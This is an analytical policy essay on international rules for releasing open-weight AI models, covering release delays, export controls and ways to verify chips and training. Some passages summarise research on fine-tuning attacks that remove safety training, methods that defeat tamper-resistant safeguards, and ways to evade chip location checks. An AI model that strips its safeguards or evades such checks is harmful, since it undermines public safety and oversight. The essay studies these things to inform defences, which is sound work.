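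Marginal risk can also understate the combined risk when many developers use it. Suppose each new open model enables five more of the 100 criminals than the model before it. Each developer can correctly say that its own model adds little risk, but six releases together enable 30 more criminals. An agreement could avoid this by comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date instead of with the previous model.

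### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer can make an open model less dangerous by leaving harmful material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models lacked that knowledge, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also resisted attempts to instill it through fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand.

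That attack used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming training takes six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly nine hours on one advanced chip, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop a group with a few dozen chips and several weeks. But such a group would have to collect the filtered-out text itself, and for rare biological knowledge that may be harder than the training.

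The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore recover some of what its developer removed.

Other researchers leave the knowledge in and try to make the safeguards hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a method that survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) then found that small changes to the attack could defeat it, in some cases just a different random starting point. Claims of tamper resistance are therefore weak evidence until people trying to break the safeguards have tested them.

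Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Few people need detailed text about enhancing a virus, but finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary debugging, and a model without that skill would program poorly. Some Chinese developers have begun reducing their models' offensive abilities anyway. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

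### Testing "The Open-Weight Paradox"

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes argues that closing access to open models without offering a supervised alternative moves the danger somewhere less visible. He expects people who lose an open model to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers, and poorer countries to depend even more on American and Chinese clouds. He would rather build safeguards into chips and have an international body oversee them, which raises verification problems.

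The figures on cloud regions support his premise about dependence well. He is also right that closed models, like open ones, are vulnerable to fine-tuning. In a 2024 study that he cites, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten examples and less than $0.20. But OpenAI can screen the examples that customers submit or end the service, whereas a developer has no such control over a model that people have downloaded.

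The evidence for displacement is much weaker. Gomes cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips after limits on hardware, and a Gartner survey of 302 security leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools their employers prohibited. Neither case involves a government or developer withholding weights, so neither can show where users of those weights would go.

The claim about visibility is also in tension with Gomes's own observation that programs such as Ollama let people run open models at home, where no cloud provider can monitor them. Running a private copy is already one of the least visible ways to use AI. If some of those users moved to a hosted service, even a foreign one, at least one company could see what they were doing.

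His comparison with encryption has a similar problem. The United States failed to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s because people could copy the code. A good programmer could also write encryption software from a published description. Training a leading model, however, may take $100 million worth of chips, so far fewer suppliers are possible, and an agreement that included all of them could achieve more than the encryption rules did.

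Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, so his argument leaves room for withholding only the few most capable models. That rule would not affect most of the users he worries about. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, and at one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of at least 25 Nvidia H100s. A ministry with a few ordinary servers could not run it, and Gomes's case for poorer countries depends on smaller models.

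Those countries would still lose the price competition among companies that rent out open models, since a withheld model has only one seller. Outside developers could also no longer freely distil small models from the best large ones. The original developer could reduce the loss by publishing a small version after testing it.

Displacement would depend heavily on who withheld the models. If only American companies did so, users could switch to Chinese models almost at once. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) opposes an American ban for this reason. If the United States and China both withheld their best models, users would have to use slightly older ones. The paradox is therefore a good argument against a ban by one country, but a much weaker one against a narrow joint limit.

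### Who benefits from each position

Nvidia favours open models and publishes its own, the Nemotron family. It also sells the chips that run them, and there are more chip buyers when thousands of organisations host their own models than when a few companies host them all.

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and has warned about misuse of powerful models. Its safety concerns may be entirely sincere, but it also has a commercial interest in limits on open release, which would weaken its cheapest competitors. Amodei said in the 2025 interview that he cared about whether a rival model was good, not whether it was open, because somebody still has to pay to host a large model.

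By publishing weights, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai gain users abroad, including customers who would not send their data to a server in China. But this makes it harder to charge for the model itself. Hedlin notes that some open-weight companies struggle to raise money because investors doubt the companies can profit from something they give away.

Security researchers are divided over open-weight release. Foerster told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, and the ARTEX attacks support her claim. Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy at Hugging Face, also wants safety checks to cover the whole system, including which files and tools a model can reach. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious users, and he objects to leaving the most powerful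 systems to a few companies. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models, and Stoica co-founded Databricks, which sells services for running them. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes.

Users in middle-income countries can both benefit from open-weight release and be harmed by it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, speaks for those who want models they can control. But the four groups' victims included organisations in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia. A country that relies on free models may also have less money to defend itself against criminals who use them.

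### How capability and time change the answer

Withholding the weights of a model that writes convincing scam emails would achieve little, because many published models can already do this. The case for limits is stronger when a model can do something that no available tool can. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described the first model able to complete hacking tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. It also found that models beat its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%. Answering questions is not the same as making a weapon, but the margin gives more reason to worry about the next generation of models.

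The time an open model takes to catch up with a closed one matters as much as what it can do, provided defenders use that time. Suppose that every three months, organisations with early access to a closed model fix half of the remaining software flaws it can find. Suppose also that countries take five years to halve their weaknesses against a new pathogen, because they need to build laboratories, stockpile equipment and screen DNA orders. Both rates are invented. The table shows how much of each problem would remain when an open model caught up.

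| Time defenders have had | Software flaws remaining | Biological weaknesses remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 95% |
| 7 months | 20% | 92% |
| 10 months | 10% | 89% |
| 24 months | Under 1% | 76% |

Extending the delay before an open release from four months to ten would cut the remaining software flaws by three-quarters but would hardly help against a pathogen. A delay may therefore be enough for a model whose main danger is hacking. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, its developer would have to use filtering that outsiders had tried and failed to undo, or keep the weights private for years.

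The software column is optimistic because attackers still exploit flaws that their victims could have fixed long ago, and most organisations have no early access to advanced models. A clinic outside Anthropic's Project Glasswing might start its repairs only when an equally capable open model was released, and attackers would get that model on the same day.

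## Writing a joint rule on open-weight release

A joint rule has to specify what a developer must do between finishing a model and publishing its weights, and who can delay the release. The table lists six options from the mildest to the strictest, with rough estimates of the time each would add.

| Option | Who decides | Time added | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests before release | The developer, after seeing the results | Up to a month | Testers' time and access to an unreleased model |
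| Notice to other governments | The developer | Two to four weeks | Rivals learn about the model early |
| Fixed delay while defenders prepare | Testers, who judge whether the model passes a danger line | Three to twelve months | Lost users and revenue |
| Release with dangerous abilities removed | Testers, who try to restore the abilities | Weeks, or months if the developer has to start again | A weaker model, especially for programming |
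| Access for vetted users only | The developer or a licensing office | Days or weeks per applicant, with no end date | Excluded users and the risk of a leak |
| Ban above a threshold | Governments | Until they change the rule | Every benefit of open release for the covered models |

Shared tests leave the release decision with the developer, so they matter only if a bad result would embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits. Advance notice of a release gives other governments time to warn their hospitals and power companies. The EU already has a similar rule in Article 52 of the AI Act, which gives a developer two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold or is going to. Members of an agreement could pass such notices on to each other. But a notice about a strong hacking model would also reach intelligence agencies, and some may prefer to use the flaws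 the model finds before anyone fixes them.

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. It published smaller versions first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version. In August, more than two months before OpenAI released that version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a copy they had trained themselves.

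Adjusting a finished model to remove a dangerous ability takes weeks. Filtering the training data is more robust, but it may require retraining the model from scratch.

Vetting works better if the developer keeps the weights and approved users connect to its servers. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. Commey suggests an exception for emergency responders, who could keep a vetted copy on their own machines in case a hosted model refuses to analyse an attacker's code.

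A ban on open-weight release is the easiest option to state, but it is also the hardest to limit to the right models. It would be better to apply the ban when tests show that a model has a particular ability, such as the skill of an expert virologist, than to base it on the amount of compute used to train the model.

Commey compared four policies in a mathematical model, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards did best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start before open release in 31%, hosted access in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions used. Hosted access rose from 18% to 32% when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions. The conditions that favour each policy are more informative. Hosted access tends to do best when ordinary criminals would do severe damage with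 the model and stronger attackers would be slow to find a substitute. If those attackers can find one soon, withholding the model mostly delays defenders.

A joint rule can therefore set different requirements for different models. It could require tests and notice for all covered models, a delayed release for those that cross a cyber danger threshold, and closed weights for those that cross a biological one.

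### Open models as common ground

In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open models are the most promising place for the United States and China to start. Researchers anywhere can download an open model and check whether it meets a standard, whereas in most AI agreements each side would have to trust what the other says about models it cannot examine.

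Loke and Casper also think the two governments want similar things. Both promote open models as a source of growth, and a serious accident could turn the public in both countries against them, which Loke and Casper call a "Chernobyl Moment". Both governments have also begun looking at the risks. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models.

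Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly and take advice from developers. If it went well, the group could draft standards for high-risk open models and eventually discuss red lines. This is a modest and sensible first step, though they admit that either government may be tempted to use safety standards to hurt the other's companies.

The main weakness is that outsiders can test the weights freely only after the developer has published them, when no one can recall them. A later test can still show whether the developer told the truth. If a Chinese company certified that its model could not complete a certain attack, American testers could check, and a false claim would make them doubt its next certificate. But finding out after release is not much use if the model can help someone make a pathogen. Testing the largest models also takes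 a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, according to Commey.

Governments could also test a model earlier, before its weights are published. Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3 on its servers for 11 days before it published the weights. A joint rule could require this gap and lengthen it to 30 days, so that any government could test the model without asking for special access. Testers might underestimate the danger, because the hosted model would still have its safeguards and they could not retrain it. The developer could also publish a different version from the one it had hosted, although testers could compare the two afterwards. Someone would also need the power to stop publication if the results were bad.

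### Where governments stand

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told American AI companies that the government's voluntary programme for testing models before release would leave out open-weight models, including those from China, according to The Straits Times. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the exemption covers American open models too, but that officials might review one later if its abilities jumped. The White House does not plan to publish the programme's framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release.

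Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have the same duties to reduce risk as other developers. That seems right, at least for testing, which is much less of a burden than a ban and is most useful before an irreversible step such as releasing weights.

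In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Since then, Washington has paid more attention to where open models come from than to what they can do. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the government told federal civilian agencies in early November to remove DeepSeek's products. Officials have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (The Straits Times). A congressional report in November recommended building up American open models as an alternative. These measures might reduce dependence on China, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading a dangerous Chinese or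 American model.

On 3 December, officials met six signers of the administration's AI accord, including Meta and Nvidia, which both publish models. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. None of the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns publishing weights.

In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examined what the meetings might mean. The October draft, apparently still not final in early December, was fairly mild for open models because it provided automatic licences and exempted public technology. The ministry said it wanted to encourage open-source development,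 according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply but has chosen not to.

The EU exempts open models from some duties. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and architecture does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and customers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer of an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP normally has the same testing and security duties as a developer of a closed one.

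The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would achieve little once people have copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from a Brussels think tank, argues that current rules are poorly equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

The only text on open models that both Washington and Beijing have signed is a statement from APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum of 21 economies. On 23 July, its ministers endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). The phrase could mean almost anything from a malware scan to a six-month delay. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, thought it gave hesitant governments a way to test open models before adopting them. In November, APEC's leaders issued a joint text that only praised the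 forum's efforts to advance discussion of AI, as ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reported.

Testing before release is the option closest to official policy. Bessent wants it to be part of an exchange with China on testing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention a delay or a ban.

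### What developers already do

Some Chinese developers have become more careful without a binding rule. Ding and Anderson describe three approaches:

- Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights.
- Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

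Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a November event that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. His remark suggests that at least some developers take the risk seriously.

It is too early to call this a norm, because the companies chose different measures and have not agreed on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need one. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons, since by April it had already kept a top model closed, apparently as company strategy. Tencent and Moonshot acted after the government proposed banning exports of AI hacking tools, so they may have been anticipating the law. Z.ai's warnings are the best evidence of voluntary restraint because they came two months before that proposal, although the commerce ministry had already held its meetings by then.

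The evidence of a norm would be stronger if a developer held back a model while a competitor published a similar one, and other companies criticised the competitor. Outside testers would also have to confirm the changes. A joint rule could still build on these practices. Z.ai's warnings are the easiest to copy, because a developer can issue them without weakening or withholding its model.

### A six-month delay from start to finish

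Suppose several countries adopt a six-month delay on publishing the weights of any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least three of ten attempts. A developer in one of these countries has finished such a model and wants to publish its weights. The dates and results below are invented.

| Date | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer gives the model to its national testers | Developer |
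| 22 March | The model succeeds in four of ten attempts, and the testers notify the other members | Testers |
| 1 April | Two hundred organisations that maintain important software get hosted access, and the delay begins | Developer and government |
| 1 July | A developer outside the agreement publishes the weights of an equal model | The holdout |
| 15 July | Testers confirm that the models are equal, and members decide whether to continue the delay | Member governments |
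| 1 October | The original developer may publish | Developer |

The delay starts when defenders get access. If it started on the day of the test, a month spent arguing over contracts would leave defenders with a month less to prepare.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

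Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish their work, λ is the rate at which capable attackers find a substitute through theft, copying or other routes, and τ is the head start in years. In Commey's illustrative figures, μ is 2.5 a year, so a defender needs 4.8 months on average. λ is 0.95 a year, so an attacker needs nearly 13 months on average. With a six-month head start, the first part of the formula is 2.5 ÷ 3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 1 − e^(−1.725), or 0.82. Multiplying them gives about 60%.

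| Head start | Defenders at Commey's speed | Defenders twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the holdout releases on 1 July) | 42% | 65% |
| 6 months (the planned delay) | 60% | 80% |
| 12 months | 70% | 84% |

The holdout cuts the chance from 60% to 42%. That is a serious loss, but the members still do much better than if the developer had published at once and given defenders no head start. Making the delay longer helps less than making defenders faster. Even when the holdout releases in month three, fast defenders do better than slow defenders with the full six months. Governments that want a delay should therefore also pay people to write and install fixes.

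One possible US channel for this work is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July. It receives reports of software flaws found with AI, checks them and sends them to defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. He would also tie the delay to concrete results, such as tested patches, so that a release does not go ahead just because 1 October has arrived.

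The formula applies only to the 200 organisations with early access. Everyone else would have no head start.

On 15 July the members have to decide whether to keep their own developer waiting. Waiting would mean losing customers to the holdout for another eleven weeks, while attackers use the holdout's model anyway. Allowing the second release may add little risk, though the risk is greater if the second model is smaller or cheaper to run, because more criminals could then use it. A sensible clause would end the delay early only for a model that is no more capable and no easier to run than one already public. Defenders would keep their access and could ask for extra help.

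Under an early-release clause, a government whose developer is waiting to release a model would benefit if a foreign company published an equal one first, and might not try very hard to prevent it. Independent testers should decide whether the two models are equal, since the waiting developer has a reason to say that they are.

On 13 June 2026, the day after the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare. This gave customers who had just lost access an immediate alternative. But GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so it didn't cancel the effect of the restriction. Z.ai had probably prepared the release beforehand.

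### Hosting sites and downloaded copies

Members could ask hosting sites to list a covered model only after its developer had shown a test certificate and waited out any required delay. This would reach many users through a few companies. The hosting site Hugging Face is blocked in China, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41% of its downloads, according to The Wire China. A developer determined to avoid the rule could use a site in another country or a file-sharing network, but most users would not look there on the first day.

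Removing a model after release is much less effective. A file of 2.8 terabytes, about the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, takes just over six hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. A 30-gigabyte model takes four minutes. Even a site that reacted within a day would be too late to stop the first copies. Transpacifica expects that companies told to withdraw a model might comply formally by taking it off their main pages, with no practical effect.

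Sites can recognise an exact copy of a model by its digital fingerprint, but retraining or compressing the model changes the fingerprint. A popular model may have thousands of altered versions, and moderators would have to test suspicious files to find them.

Companies that rent out access to large models are a better target. Few people own 64 advanced chips, so most users of a model like Kimi K3 depend on somebody else's servers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A similar rule based on capability could cover models from every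 country. It would inconvenience a small gang more than a foreign intelligence agency, and it would barely affect the use of small models that run on a laptop.

### Legal limits on restricting publication

American export rules generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. Publishing weights could therefore be easier than sending them to one foreign customer, as under China's draft. The Commerce Department could write an exception that keeps published weights under the rules, as it has done for some encryption software.

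The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a bigger obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can read an idea in billions of numbers, but no American court appears to have settled the question. If weights count as speech, a ban on publishing them would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication, which American courts rarely accept.

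In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper made the order pointless by publishing similar information.

China faces fewer legal obstacles than the United States. Transpacifica believes the Chinese government already has the regulatory power to limit open releases. If both countries agreed to a permanent ban, Beijing could probably enforce it while an American company challenged it in court, so Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask whether Washington could keep its promise. A six-month delay for a model that had failed a specific test would be easier to defend, because it would be temporary and the US government could show a judge what the model did.

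## Checking that each country complies

A government that stops its own developers from releasing a model's weights will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. If a rival publishes weights, the release is easy to detect because it is public. Breaches of export controls and security requirements leave less evidence, and the company or government that committed the breach holds most of it.

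| Commitment | Evidence of a breach | Who holds the evidence | How well a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open release of a covered model | The files on a public site | Anyone | Very well, often within days |
| No chip sales to barred buyers | Trade figures, registries, chips missing from a declared site | Customs services, chipmakers, data centres | Fairly well with inspections, poorly without |
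| No unlicensed model exports | Licence records, or a foreign company running the model | The exporting government and the developer | Poorly |
| Weights secured to an agreed level | Audits, break-in tests, theft reports | The developer | Hardly at all from outside |

When a covered model appears on a public site, governments could argue about who published it. An anonymous upload might come from a thief, or from a developer that released the model deliberately and claims it was stolen. Outsiders would need the developer's access logs to tell which.

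Investigators can look for diverted chips by comparing the exports one customs service records with the imports another records. If Taiwan reports shipping $3 billion worth of servers to a country that reports receiving $2 billion, the difference should be investigated. It doesn't prove that AI chips were diverted, because customs categories mix AI servers with ordinary ones. Smugglers can also avoid creating a gap by giving both services consistent false papers. Registries and inspections give better evidence, but the host country has to allow them.

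A developer can send a large model abroad overnight over an encrypted connection. Licence records list only the transfers a government approved, and that government keeps the records. Outsiders may notice a foreign company offering the model and compare its answers with the original's. If the recipient uses the model only internally, a rival would probably need an informant to detect the transfer.

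Governments could at least make it hard to alter their licence records undetected. Each month, one government could give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of its licence file, which reveals nothing about the contents. If a dispute arose later, the first government could disclose the file, and the other could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed it.

The security of model weights is the hardest to check. The clearest outside evidence of weak protection is a successful theft, which the thief will not disclose, especially if they work for the government doing the checking.

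This ranking suggests that rivals should start with limits on open release, since each can check the other's compliance without permission. But a secret transfer of weights to a single dangerous recipient could also do great harm, and a rival would be much less likely to discover it.

### Methods that governments could use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the broadest survey of methods. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars, and they want checks that make cheating at least 100 times slower or more expensive. They focus mainly on limits on training, but the same methods can locate chips for export control. The table draws on their readiness estimates, which were rough and are now two years old.

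| Method | How it works | What the other side learns | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Governments list their covered models, chip sites and licences | Whatever the government chooses to list | Yes, but weak alone |
| Chip registry | Owners report each chip's identity, location and resale | The size and location of a country's computing power | Yes, for new chips |
| Data centre inspections | Inspectors match chips to the registry and install cameras | Chip numbers, building layout and possibly customers | Yes, if the host agrees |
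| Satellite and power monitoring | Analysts look for construction, cooling equipment and heavy electricity use | Only what the site cannot hide | Yes, for large sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report breaches through protected channels | Anything the witness knows, including unrelated secrets | Yes |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | A chip, or a processor beside it, sends signed statements | A narrow fact, such as the chip's rough location | Location checks partly, the rest no |

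A chip registry is easiest to start at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip there and use its documents to trace it to the data centre. Older chips are harder to register because millions were already in use by 2024 and nobody had tracked them centrally.

Inspectors would visit declared sites, pick chips at random and check their identities. Between visits, cameras and guarded gates could show whether anyone had moved equipment. START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, provides a precedent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how each country kept inspectors around the clock at certain of the other's sites to examine every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

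Inspectors should also visit at random times or at very short notice. The Chip Security Act, the American bill on tracking exported chips, accepts "periodic" audits as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows the date can rearrange the evidence before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, especially given the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

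Satellites can spot large building projects but cannot reliably tell AI data centres from other data centres. Power use doesn't help much to identify small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, some 500 data centres worldwide had capacities above 10 megawatts. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 5,000 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two months. A state could also link 20 such sites to train a much larger model, at some extra cost.

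Whistleblowers can reveal violations that satellite images and serial-number checks miss. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. In May, Senator Warner's office (2026) announced that the Senate had passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. An informant in an authoritarian country would need protection as well as money, so both papers suggest asylum, which Scher would extend to the informant's family.

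### Checking the training and the tests

A country might also train a covered model and never declare it. Inspectors could look for this by accounting for how a data centre used its chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If the operator proves that 80% of that capacity went to permitted work, 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain unaccounted for, which is too little for a secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP but enough for several of 10²⁴ FLOP.

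To prove what its chips did, the operator would save copies of its models during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would then rerun a few short segments of the training and check whether they got the same result, using a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code. But training often repeats calculations to save memory, so a job that needs 10²⁵ FLOP may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could claim that the extra computation went to these repeats and spend it on secret training instead.

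Limits on the connections between chips would reveal less to inspectors. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions, since sending text requires little data, but the groups could not easily train one large model together. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment could enforce these limits without giving inspectors any access to code. They warn that better methods for training over slow connections could defeat the limits.

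A developer could submit one model for joint testing and release another. To detect this, a protected area of the chip could compute and sign a fingerprint of the model's weights during the test and again when the model went into service. Matching fingerprints would show that the model was the same without revealing the weights. In 2024, however, the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 worked only on a single chip, and the largest models need more than one.

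### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and records the matching public key.
2. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.
5. Other servers repeat the test, and the distances together show roughly where the chip is.

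No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip smuggled to Guangzhou, in southern China, would be about 2,500 kilometres away, so its answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. The smuggler could delay the answer further but could not get it below that minimum.

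The method works badly near a border. The distance between Hanoi and the Chinese city of Nanning, about 330 kilometres, adds only about two milliseconds to the round trip, which ordinary network delays could hide. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of the chip in Guangzhou. A chip with no internet connection would not respond at all, so the rules would have to make a long silence grounds for inspection.

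*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. The semiconductor industry has publicly doubted that tracking is feasible, but US congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that delay-based checks would be the cheapest way to comply with the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

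On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps the Commerce Department check chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery. The company has not announced penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

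Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the customer's servers to send readings to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations can also prove cryptographically that their components are genuine. The software does not support this feature on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so an operator may find it easier to fake readings from those chips. Even a correct location reading does not show who is using the chip over the internet.

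The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December, would also require chipmakers to tell the government when they suspect a diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips.

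### Hardware that can prove more than location

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal for proving many other facts about how someone uses a chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a device that would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor".
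2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record or encrypt it.
3. The processor signs a statement about the work. Thousands of devices can combine their statements into one, such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train", without revealing the exact figure or the code.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors erase the secret key, so the device can no longer sign anything. They could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.
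5. The owner, or a group of governments, can add rules that the processor enforces. It might refuse to let the chip run unless its software has been updated in the past three months.

The most useful application for nonproliferation may be a safer way to export models, where only approved devices could unlock the weights, and only while the safeguards were running. A hospital abroad could then run a closed model privately on its own premises, but could not copy it or remove the safeguards.

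No chipmaker appears to sell a device with all these features. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and support simpler rules. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers would need one to two years to develop a sealed box for existing chips and another year to mass-produce and install it. Building the same protection into new AI chips would take longer, and those chips would then need more than a year to replace most of the old ones.

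### Trusting a chip that the rival designed

American companies design most of the chips that such a system would use, so China would have to trust that the guarantee processor did only what the United States said it did. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor.

American proposals are unlikely to calm such fears. The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate chips, but not to switch them off. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Whoever issued the licences could disable a foreign data centre by refusing to renew them.

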